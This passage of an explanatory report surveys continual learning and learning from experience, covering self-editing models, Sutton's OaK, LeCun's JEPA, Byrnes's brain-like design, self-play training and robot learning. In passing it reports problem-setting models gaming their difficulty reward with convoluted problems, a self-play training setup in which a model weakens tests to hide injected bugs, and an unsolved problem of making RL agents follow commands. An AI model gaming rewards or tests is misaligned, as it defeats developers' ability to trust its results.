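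The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight such sessions. The best of the other three edits raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, which made the model less likely to run out of tokens before answering. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the token limit. When a 9-billion-weight model in the same family tried to edit itself, it could no longer solve any of the test problems.

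It is remarkable that a model can do this, but this is still far from learning a job. The edit seems to have corrected a bad habit rather than taught the model any mathematics. Every session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not accumulate. The method also needs graded answers, which employers can rarely provide in large numbers.

### What companies have said and released

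In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution, according to the publication Transformer. At Google, Jeff Dean has said that future Gemini models could incorporate Titans.

In August 2026, Patel was still writing about continual learning as something yet to come, and in November Fan and colleagues described language models as trained once and then frozen. Companies have mainly offered users memory files, longer contexts, automatic summaries of long sessions, and new models every few months.

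In the Training Data interview, Javed accepted Cursor's Composer and Tab as real examples of continual learning but called the method inefficient. Cursor has to pool data from many users to avoid damaging the model's old skills, so anyone trying to teach it something specific competes with everyone else's preferences. This kind of learning improves the product, but it doesn't give the model a colleague's knowledge of a particular office.

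### Whether notes and new models are enough

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks Patel has misdescribed the problem. In a 2025 reply in his newsletter, Interconnects, he called it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that models have had little to work with because hardly anyone has put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model can read. Everything he had published in the newsletter came to only about 500,000 tokens, which some models could already take in at once. He expected models to handle context better in 2026, and to show something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. He thought language models would never learn as people do, but that they didn't need to, just as aeroplanes don't need to flap their wings.

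One of Patel's own stories supports this. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, but it began to make good ones after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result. He complained that this ability was gone by the next session. If his account is right, the model could learn his taste from text, and saving the whole session might keep most of the benefit. Patel answers that summaries leave out what matters. He says Claude Code often undid improvements they had worked out together because the session summary had lost the reason for them. That is a good objection to short summaries, but a weaker one to complete records in a long context.

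*Prosaic Continual Learning* reaches a similar conclusion to Lambert's and adds that new models will supply whatever notes can't. Each new model inherits the old notes, compresses them and has greater general ability. The two months or so between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are close to the 50 days in the post's example. But a new model has no practice at one company's work unless the developer trained it on that company's records, which many firms would not allow.

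A commenter under the post suggests training specialised copies instead. A company could train a general model for legal work, then train copies of it for each country, law firm and even department. The commenter thinks this is rare only because general models improve too quickly for it to be worthwhile. This approach could well work for large professions, but not for a single employee's job, because even a month of one person's work provides very little training data.

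Greenblatt thinks the gap between this kind of training and human learning is one of degree. People notice when something goes well or badly and learn a lot from each case, whereas models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples. If he is right, Patel's argument partly repeats the argument about slow learning, and any progress on sample efficiency would help address both.

Personal copies are also expensive to run. One set of weights can serve many users at once, and Patel calculates that a model like DeepSeek V3 should produce more than 2,400 pieces of text at the same time to use its hardware well. A person with a private copy of all the weights might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. Small additions such as LoRA reduce this cost because users can still share the main weights. If a job needs deeper changes, large organisations will be able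 to afford them long before individuals can.

### Observations that would settle it

The cleanest test would give two copies of one model the same job and experience. Both would keep complete notes, but only one would also update its weights. If the copy with fixed weights stopped improving after a few weeks and the other did not, Patel would have good evidence for his second premise. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) uses a small version of this design. It trains a model on 20 facts one at a time, checks whether the model still remembers the earlier ones, and compares the result with the original model given the fact in its prompt. A test of skills would tell us more, because notes work best for facts.

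Another commenter under *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but cannot reach the level of the best human players from about as much practice as they had. The post's author replies that a model playing an invented game could write down its mistakes and get better each time. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle this, because its games are short and have only a few rules. A better test would have a model with fixed weights play a new game thousands of times. The game would need to be as deep as chess but invented for the test, so that the model couldn't rely on what people have already written about it. If the model levelled off as a decent amateur and then improved after updates to its weights, notes would not be enough.

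An employer could test the third premise by giving a model with fixed weights a demanding job for a year. If the model improved as much as a new human colleague, the premise would be false for that job. The employer would have to keep the same model all year, even if better ones came out, because an upgrade could also explain the improvement.

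## How a closed-loop self-learning system would work

A system that learned while in use would continuously repeat a short cycle: sense, predict, choose, act, compare, and update. Researchers largely agree on this cycle but disagree about what the system should start with and where its measure of success should come from.

### One cycle at an unfamiliar door

Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the loop in its simplest form. In each cycle, an agent acts, receives an input and updates its internal state. The input consists of an observation and a reward, and the agent's task is to maximize the sum of its future rewards. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three components within the agent: a value estimator, which predicts future reward; a policy, which picks actions; and an optional world model.

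Suppose a delivery robot reaches a kind of door that is new to it. It earns a reward of 1 for getting through and 0 for every other step. Its camera shows a closed door with a lever, and its value estimator rates this situation at 0.5. An open door would rate 1, and a released latch 0.8. The world model gives a push a 10% chance of opening the door, and gives pressing the lever a 70% chance of releasing the latch. If an action fails, the robot is back at 0.5. A discount of 0.9 per step makes later rewards count for less, so the two actions are worth

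push: 0.9 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.495

press the lever: 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.639

The robot presses the lever, and the latch clicks. The world model had assigned this outcome a 70% probability, and training raises that probability for similar levers, much as pretraining raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Training also corrects the value estimator using the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the new situation, minus the estimated value of the old one.

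error = r + γ V(new) − V(old) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22

With a step size of 0.1, the value of standing at the closed door becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522.

The robot learned from the rise in its expected reward, before the delivery ended and any reward arrived. Sutton published this method in 1988. It is useful because most steps in a long task earn no reward, but it is slow. If the released latch keeps its value of 0.8, the value of the closed door moves towards 0.72, and the robot needs 22 successes to cover nine-tenths of the gap.

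Next the robot pushes, and nothing happens, because the door opens towards it. The error is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08, which lowers the value of the released latch slightly, to 0.792. The world model learns more from the failure. It had predicted that a push would work, and once training corrects this prediction, pulling becomes the better choice. The robot can also use its model between deliveries to practise on simulated doors and update its values.

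### Silver and Sutton's Era of Experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, propose that agents learn mostly from data they produce by acting. They argue that the best human data will soon run out, while an agent's own experience gets richer as the agent improves. Their leading example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

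Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant that would follow one person for months or years through a wearable device, in a single stream of experience instead of separate conversations. Before recommending a gym, it would use a world model to predict the effect on the person's heart rate and sleep, and afterwards it would correct the model. They call its reward grounded because it would come from measurements such as resting heart rate.

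Silver and Sutton contrast this with prejudgement, in which an expert rates advice before anyone has followed it. Someone who only reads a strange cake recipe may mark it down even though the cake would have tasted wonderful, and a system trained on such ratings will never learn to suggest it. People can still give feedback based on the result, for example by eating the cake and rating it. Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what an agent can discover. That seems right for the kind of human-feedback training that produced InstructGPT. It doesn't apply to training on tasks whose answers can be checked, and the proofs of 2026 went well beyond what any person had shown.

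This design still uses human data as a starting point, but Silver and Sutton warn that a system limited to human thought inherits human errors. A system trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it.

They argue that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. But they also call for better ways to estimate values from long, unfinished streams, explore the real world, model it and reason over longer periods, which together make up most of the learning cycle. Silver now has funding to attempt this through his company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe according to Fortune (2026).

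### Sutton's OaK architecture

Sutton's own design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), is stricter because it starts with no knowledge of any particular world. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as pressing the lever until the latch clicks. Knowledge here means predictions about where options lead. According to *The Oak Architecture*, the NeurIPS abstract of one of Sutton's talks, every component learns continually and every weight has its own learned step size.

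The new element is how the agent builds concepts. MIT CSAIL lists five steps in its announcement of a 2026 lecture: create a new feature, pose the subproblem of achieving it, learn to solve the subproblem, learn a model of the solution, and plan with that model. At the door, the feature might be the click of the latch. The robot practises until it can produce the click reliably, then learns that this takes about two seconds and works on most doors with levers. It can then plan with "release the latch" as a single step instead of hundreds of small motor commands. Later features, such as being in the next room, can build on this one.

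Richard Sutton argued that nobody could build in all the subproblems a mind will need, so the mind has to set its own. He illustrated this with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, trying to make a sound happen again (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026).

Subproblems could also teach an agent to achieve a feature in a harmful way. Suppose ramming the door releases the latch in one step but does damage that gives a reward of −3, while working the lever takes four steps with a reward of −0.1 each. An agent rewarded only for achieving the feature quickly will ram the door. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes that a subproblem should keep the ordinary rewards and add a bonus for ending with the feature. With a bonus of 1, ramming scores 1 − 3 = −2 and working the lever scores 1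 − 0.4 = 0.6.

That paper worked through the steps one at a time in a small simulated world of four rooms. It did not yet run them all at once or include a method for deciding what the agent should plan about. Sutton told his MIT audience in May 2026 that he had no large-scale example mainly because continual learning was not yet reliable. He still expects the core of a generally intelligent agent to fit into "something like five pages of code". A program that short could still need an enormous amount of experience before it did anything useful.

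In 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to work on the missing pieces. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, so they can't mix in old examples, the usual protection against forgetting. The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts. That allows each weight 20 trillionths of a joule per second, which is less than it takes to fetch one weight from today's memory chips. Nearly all the weights would therefore have to be idle at any given moment.

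### LeCun's world model and built-in costs

LeCun (2022) argues in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that a system should learn as much as it can before it acts, because real trials are slow and sometimes dangerous. A self-driving car trained only by reinforcement learning might need thousands of trials to learn to slow down for a bend, while a person with a feel for how heavy objects move slows down the first time.

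Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a system with six modules. The perception module estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts what will happen, the cost module rates each state, the actor proposes actions, the short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

The world model uses LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It doesn't predict the next camera image. An encoder turns the present image x and a later image y into abstract descriptions, and a predictor tries to get from the first description to the second:

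prediction error = D(Enc(y), Pred(Enc(x), a, z))

Here, a is the action, D measures the distance between two descriptions, and z stands for whatever the first image doesn't show, such as which way the door swings. The encoder can leave out the grain of the wood and the reflections in the glass, which the predictor could never get right.

This freedom means the encoder could give every image the same description, in which case the error would always be zero and the model would be useless. Training therefore also has to make the descriptions carry as much information about the images as possible. It also has to keep the amount of information in z small, because otherwise z could simply contain the answer. LeCun thinks it is still unclear how best to limit z in this way.

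As in model predictive control, the system plans by simulating several series of movements and adding up the predicted costs of each. Every module is differentiable, so an algorithm can calculate how a slight change in one part affects the result. The robot can therefore determine that pulling a little harder would lower the predicted cost, without trying many pulls on the real door. A simpler network can then learn to reproduce the finished plans, so the robot can open doors without planning each time.

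LeCun's formula for the cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms are fixed, built-in costs for conditions such as excessive force or a low battery. The TC terms are learned critics that predict future built-in costs and can also represent temporary subgoals. The configurator sets the weights u and v to suit the task.

Reward plays only a minor part in this. In slides for a talk that April, LeCun (2022) estimated that reinforcement learning provides a few bits of information for some samples, human labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and video prediction provides millions. The video estimate has the same weakness as his comparison of a child's data with a language model's, because most of the bits in a video describe details like wood grain, which JEPA is designed to discard. His low estimate for reinforcement learning is more convincing, since a single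 success or failure gives very little information about which of a thousand movements mattered.

In this design, people supply unlabeled video. They can also supply demonstrations, from which a critic infers what the expert was trying to achieve. LeCun acknowledged in 2022 that it was an open question whether anyone could train a JEPA with several levels of abstraction from video. He called the configurator the "most mysterious" part because nothing in the proposal specifies how it would learn to break a task into subgoals. OaK proposes a way to do that, and JEPA offers a way to learn features, which OaK needs, so on paper each design fills some of the other's gaps.

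### Byrnes's brain-like design

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a system modeled on the brain in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*. Most of its parts learn from scratch, but the Steering Subsystem is fixed from the start and contains innate drives, such as pain being bad and eating when hungry being good. A thought generator uses a learned world model to produce thoughts and plans. Thought Assessors learn to guess what signals from the Steering Subsystem a thought will lead to. The most important one, the value function, guesses how good or bad the thought is overall.

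Suppose the robot's thought generator proposes ramming the door. If earlier collisions triggered a pain signal, the assessors give the plan a low rating and the robot drops it without moving. If the robot rams the door anyway, the actual signal overrides their prediction, and the assessors train on the difference between the two.

Byrnes's model closely resembles LeCun's design. LeCun's built-in costs correspond to the Steering Subsystem and his critic to the value function, and he compares the built-in costs to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Byrnes and LeCun differ on how hard the innate part would be to write. LeCun suggests, among other things, a drive that lowers the cost when the robot perceives joy in people nearby. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that programmers would have to write such reward functions in code, not in natural language, which is easy for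 "force above 50 newtons" but not for "joy in a nearby person."

Such a system could learn from human data, as a child learns from books, but the design doesn't start from it. Two major parts still have to be built: a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and a set of drives that would produce the behaviour people want. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement-learning agents, but denies that the two researchers know how to make such agents follow commands or care about human welfare.

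### Closing the loop around a GPT-style model

In his interview with Sutton, Patel defended a different plan, which starts with a language model and adds learning from experience. Many of the parts already exist. A GPT-style model can take in camera images as well as text, propose an action, predict the result in words, and then process what actually happened. A program or a second model can score the outcome, and reinforcement learning can update the weights. Composer already uses a loop like this for code edits.

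The language model has read about levers, sliding doors and signs that say "pull", so its first few attempts at opening the door will probably be sensible. An untrained OaK agent might move its arm aimlessly for days before it produced a click it could learn from.

Silver and Sutton are more open to this plan than Sutton's other work suggests. They write that an agent could use a language model's reasoning to select actions while planning, or to simulate their consequences. They also count adaptation within a session as learning, even if no weights change.

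In 2026, Sutton argued that generative AI imitates well but cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. But something outside the model can evaluate them. A proof checker did so for AlphaProof and for the computer-checked proofs of 2026, and a sensor on the far side of the door could do so for the robot. The objection is stronger for tasks with no such check.

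Byrnes's 2020 post *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* raised an older doubt, about the network itself. It argued that AlphaZero searches through possible moves because engineers programmed it to, and that a network that had to imitate such a search might be a million times less efficient. It also argued that the fixed number of layers would limit how long a model could think. Reasoning models have since overcome much of this limit by writing thousands of tokens before they answer, each of which passes through all the layers. In 2023, Byrnes added a note telling readers not to assume that he still agrees with the post. Its other main objection, that the model couldn't permanently add a new concept to what it knows, still applies to models with fixed weights.

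According to Training Data, Sutton now says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. A supporter of the rival plan could accept that estimate and still disagree with him about whether engineers can add the other three-quarters to existing language models or must build those parts first.

### What each design changes

| Design | Main supply of data | Limit set by human knowledge | Who defines success |
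|---|---|---|---|
| Era of Experience | Agents' own long streams of experience | Weak wherever results are measurable | Developers choose signals; users adjust them |
| OaK | The agent's own experience only | None, but no head start either | Whoever supplies the reward; the agent sets subproblems |
| LeCun's design | Mostly video, then some action | Weak, since video shows events directly | Developers, through fixed costs |
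| Byrnes's design | The system's own lifetime of experience | None built in | Developers, through innate drives |
| Loop around a GPT-style model | Human text, then the model's own attempts | Sets the start; attempts can pass it where a check exists | Test programs, model judges and users |

The designs differ a great deal in the first two columns but hardly at all in the last, because people still define success in every design. They do so by choosing a measure, whereas in human-feedback training they rank answers.

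The difference between human data and experience is also less sharp than it looks in the table. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but people are a large part of what it experiences. An OaK agent in an office would likewise learn a good deal from people, such as those who held doors open for it.

### Where the reward comes from

According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*, OaK rests on the reward hypothesis, that every goal comes down to maximising a single number. The hypothesis may be true, but it doesn't help us choose the number. Silver and Sutton reply that the world offers many candidates, including profit, exam results, energy use and likes. They also cite an argument that one simple reward might be enough to produce broad abilities. For example, a robot that earned a point for each parcel it delivered would eventually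 have to learn to handle doors, lifts and icy steps, and to deal with suspicious receptionists. That is plausible, but it only addresses how capable the robot would become, and a capable robot might still pursue the wrong goal, such as delivering parcels quickly to the wrong desk.

Silver and Sutton accept that a single fixed signal doesn't suit an assistant that has to serve many purposes. They suggest a second network that combines signals into a reward and learns from the user how to combine them. Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the network starts with

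reward = 0.5 × (daily steps / 10,000) + 0.5 × (hours of sleep / 8)

A week of 12,000 steps a day and 5 hours of sleep a night scores 0.91, and a week of 8,000 steps and 8 hours scores 0.90, so the assistant will push slightly for the first. If the user complains of being tired and training then changes the coefficients to 0.3 for steps and 0.7 for sleep, the first week scores 0.80 and the second 0.94. One complaint has changed how the system will score every later day. This is what Silver and Sutton mean when they say that a little human data could support a lot of autonomous learning.

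The goal is now the user's satisfaction, and the steps and hours are only a means to it. Human judgement therefore limits the system again, though the limit is higher because people can judge results better than proposals. Users can correct only what they notice. If the extra walking wears out a knee over ten years, the user will notice too late to prevent the damage.

LeCun makes the opposite choice and forbids any change to the built-in costs, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. This also makes any mistake in them permanent. Engineers can correct an adjustable reward, but they have to keep correcting it, as Cursor's engineers found with Composer. The configurator gives LeCun's system some flexibility, although he warns that too much flexibility could make the basic drives hard to control.

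### Whether curiosity could replace a designer's choice

A learning system can measure the error of its own predictions without a sensor on the door or feedback from a user. A designer could make that error the reward, so that the robot seeks out situations its world model predicts badly. The robot would then try unfamiliar doors without instructions.

A robot rewarded for prediction error would also be easily distracted. Suppose a television beside the door shows static. The robot's prediction error for the door falls from 0.8 on the first attempt to 0.4, 0.1 and then zero as it learns. Its error for the static stays at 0.9 because static is unpredictable, so the robot will end up watching the television. Rewarding accurate predictions would be no better, because the robot would then look at a blank wall, which is the easiest thing to predict.

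Rewarding the fall in the error works better. The robot then earns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for practising on the door, and nothing for watching the static. It practises on the door until it has mastered it, then moves on. An abstract world model like JEPA might also help, by leaving the static out of its descriptions. But it might also leave out something important that it can't yet predict, such as the faint sound of a failing hinge.

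Even a well-designed curiosity drive gives a robot no reason to prefer opening a door to breaking it, since both outcomes are interesting until the robot understands them. In a kitchen full of glass bottles, a robot driven only by curiosity would drop many of them. None of the designs relies on curiosity alone. LeCun includes it as one of several drives, to give the world model varied training data. In OaK, the agent plays with subproblems because the skills may later earn reward. Silver and Sutton list curiosity among the techniques that keep an agent from getting stuck in a routine. A designer can let curiosity determine what the agent practises, but still has to specify the goal of the practice.

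People have purposes that no engineer gave them. Natural selection shaped their drives by keeping whatever left more descendants. Developers could imitate this by running thousands of agents with different reward functions and keeping the ones that did best, but they would have to choose the test of "best", so they would still be setting the purpose. An agent that had to earn the cost of its own electricity and hardware might come closest to selection without a designer. Its customers would then set the reward through what they were willing to pay for.

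## What learning by interaction has achieved so far

A learner needs somewhere to practise as well as a reward. Learning by interaction has generally achieved more in environments that are easier to copy and score. Board games are the easiest, followed by mathematics and software, while homes, factories and laboratories are much harder.

### Board games

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, started with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi or Go. Its network reads a position and outputs a probability p for each legal move, along with a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, a search program uses the rules to look ahead, concentrating on the moves the network favours, and arrives at its own probabilities π, which are usually better. When the game ends with result z, training reduces

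loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Suppose the network valued a position at 0.2 and gave a knight move a probability of 10%, the search raised this to 60%, and AlphaZero won. Training then moves the value towards 1 and the probability of the knight move towards 60%. The next search starts from better guesses, so it produces better targets.

The search plays the role of the human expert in DAgger, supplying a better move for every position the learner reaches. This works only because the rules define exactly what each move does and who has won. A computer can also repeat the game very quickly. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, which would take two people about 5,000 years at an hour per game. It then beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, by 155 wins to 6 in a 1,000-game match, with the rest drawn.

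### Tasks that a model sets itself

A program can check answers in mathematics and software, but there is no opponent to supply the next problem. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both set the problems and solve them. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. It earns 1 for a correct solution. For setting a problem, it earns

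reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1

A problem gets a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it in one of eight attempts, and zero if the model never solves it. Training therefore favours problems that the model can solve, but only rarely.

The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They started from a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 that its developer had trained for coding. The model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model had practised only on code.

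The "zero" refers only to the practice problems, because the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The gain also depended on the starting model. A Qwen coding model with 3 billion weights gained 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights and averaged only 3.4% in mathematics beforehand, gained 3.2 points overall, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on problems collected by people. Practising on problems it sets itself seems to work best for a model that is already fairly good.

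Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out another limit in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. A person who could practise only with a Python interpreter would master Python but never learn what real software projects contain. They therefore had a 32-billion-weight model practise by breaking and then repairing real projects. To break a project, the model works out how to run its tests, deletes code or undoes an old improvement, and weakens the tests to hide the damage. To repair it, the model receives the missing tests and has to make the software pass them.

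The model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on a set of 500 real software problems and by 7.8 points on a harder set of 731. It scored higher on both sets than the same model did after training on descriptions and tests that people had prepared for the same projects. Tasks a model sets itself can therefore train it better than tasks people prepare. But people had written the projects, and the researchers had to tell the model how to break them. When they asked for bugs without explaining how to create them, it mostly made trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1.

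### Why self-set practice tends to stall

Over longer runs, the part of the system that sets problems can learn to game its reward by writing needlessly convoluted problems, which the solver often fails but may learn nothing useful from. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this in formal mathematics, where more than 80% of the new problems eventually had conclusions that strung alternatives together with "or". They added a guide, another copy of the starting model, which scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the solver hasn't yet proved. The reward for difficulty is multiplied by the guide's score, so a hard problem that is unclear or irrelevant receives little reward.

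After 200 rounds, their model with 7 billion weights had proved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights. That comparison favors the small model, which had about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on the successful ones, while the large model had four attempts. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point, and the researchers estimate that their method would eventually prove 7% more theorems than it would. People chose the target theorems, and the researchers wrote the guide's instructions after reading many flawed problems from a trial run.

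Other experiments suggest that stalling is the normal outcome. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that removing the filter on which problems enter training caused irreversible collapse, whatever the reward. This also happened in a tiny artificial programming language, so quirks of Python can't explain it. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reaches much the same conclusion about collapse. It describes successors to Absolute Zero such as R-Zero and Agent0, which extends the method to tasks that involve tools. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a loop can keep producing data that contain nothing more for the model to learn, and recommends letting the loop look for new material outside.

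*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues mathematically that a closed loop cannot add information on its own. This may be right in the technical sense of "information", but a system can still improve a great deal without adding any. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero's games against itself added no information in that sense, yet training on them took it from random play to beating the best existing program. However, a closed loop cannot discover facts that its rules don't determine, such as the viscosity of a new lubricant.

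### Robots that learn from their own trials

Many robots now run on models derived from language models. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates this approach to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had trained this language model, which could also process images, to output robot actions directly. Such models usually learn from demonstrations first. A person steers the robot's arms by remote control, and supervised training fits the model to the recorded movements. Like the imitation-trained car, the resulting robot recovers badly from its own mistakes, and it is unlikely to work faster than the person it copied. Practice can help with both problems, but it requires a way to score the robot's attempts.

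*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, combined the two methods. Its model is built on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion weights that processes text and images, and it first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each new task, people give further demonstrations. The robots then attempt the task themselves, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.

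A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, which shows whether an action helped:

advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps taken

If the network estimates 300 steps left, and 50 steps later it estimates 220, the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, an advantage of 30. If it instead estimates 280, the advantage is −30. Each action gets the label "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and the model trains on all the actions with the label as part of its input. When the robot is in use, the label is always "positive", so the model can learn from bad attempts without repeating them.

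The tasks included making a double espresso on a commercial machine, folding 11 types of laundry and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. On espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The system succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, and it once made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

This took surprisingly little practice. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without corrections, raised the number folded per hour by 50%. Box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In another test, after two rounds of 600 attempts, the robots mostly stopped folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down and succeeded 97% of the time.

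But people still scored the attempts and reset the scene. The model also didn't learn continuously. After each round, training restarted from the original pretrained weights, using all the data collected so far, because this helped keep the model from drifting.

The best results of 2026 come from robots that share their experience. In the 96-robot system, the model learns mainly from other robots' successes and less from human demonstrations, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026). *Learning from Fleet Experience* compares this method with others, including the one behind π∗0.6. Each figure is a success rate over 120 attempts.

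| Task | Demonstrations only | With human corrections | π∗0.6's method | Shared robot experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes | 65% | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| Plugging in a phone | 16% | 60% | 83% | 98% |
| Assembling a stool | 63% | 82% | 85% | 93% |

The people who ran the comparison had designed the winning method, so the differences between the last two columns may somewhat overstate its advantage. The improvement over demonstrations alone is too large to explain that way. Success at plugging in a phone also rose with the number of robots sharing their experience, from 40% with two to 90% with four and 98% with 16. People still had to supply the first demonstrations.

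### World models that plan and adapt

LeCun's approach uses much less robot data. In 2025, Meta prepared V-JEPA 2 for planning by training it on about 62 hours of robot recordings, after it had already learned from a million hours of video. The recordings had no rewards or task labels, but the model learned from them to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. Given a picture of the goal, it could compare possible movements and choose the one whose predicted result was closest to the picture. In laboratories new to the model, it picked up and moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, with people also supplying pictures of the intermediate steps.

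That is an impressive result for 62 hours of recordings, but moving a cup is far simpler than making espresso. 蒋 (2026) notes in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese article on world models, that V-JEPA 2's abstract descriptions have not been clearly shown to be rich enough for planning in open surroundings.

V-JEPA 2's weights stayed fixed while it planned. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), a New York University project that LeCun co-supervised, lets some of the weights change. After each short series of movements, the system compares its prediction with what happened, makes one small update, which adds at most 0.03 seconds, and plans again. In a simulated task of pushing objects to a target, these updates nearly doubled the success rate on shapes the model had never seen. They also partly made up for a lack of training data. For a model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single shape,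 they raised the success rate on shapes it knew from 28% to 61%. A model trained on 16 times as many recordings reached 44% without updates.

It would be natural to conclude that the model had learned how the new objects move. Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GOALPOST*, tested this and found a simpler explanation for most of the gain. Suppose the target is 50 centimetres away, and the model predicts that a soft push will move the object 44 centimetres and a hard push 49. It chooses the hard push. But both predictions are 6 centimetres too low, so the object goes 55 centimetres. If the update adds 6 to every prediction, the model will choose the soft push next time and hit the target. It has learned nothing new about the difference between the two pushes, and aiming the old model at 44 centimetres would have had the same effect:

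distance(prediction + shift, goal) = distance(prediction, goal − shift)

Zou and colleagues measured this common shift and added it to the original model's predictions. On four shapes, this alone recovered 94% of the 25-point gain from updating the weights. When they removed the shift and kept the rest of the update, almost none of the gain remained. Adding the shift helped in all 32 settings, but removing it eliminated most of the gain in only 18, so other changes may matter more in the others.

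This correction is useful, like a golfer's allowance for the wind, but it is much less than learning how an unfamiliar object behaves. AdaJEPA also returns to its original weights at the start of each episode, so its corrections don't accumulate.

### Experiments in a laboratory

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, announced that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the laboratory's machines prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method.

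The model chose physical experiments, received the results and chose again, so the loop was closed. But the model's weights did not change. People had chosen the protein and the measure of success, and they still prepared and loaded materials. The loop ran only six times, so most of the progress depended on testing about 6,000 mixtures at once.

### What physical experience costs

A million trials of one minute each would take a single robot about 694 days without a break. A thousand robots could finish them in about 17 hours. AlphaZero played about 1,360 complete games of chess per second. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cites QT-Opt, an early system that learned to pick up objects through more than 580,000 real grasps. Even at ten seconds per grasp, those would take one robot about 67 days.

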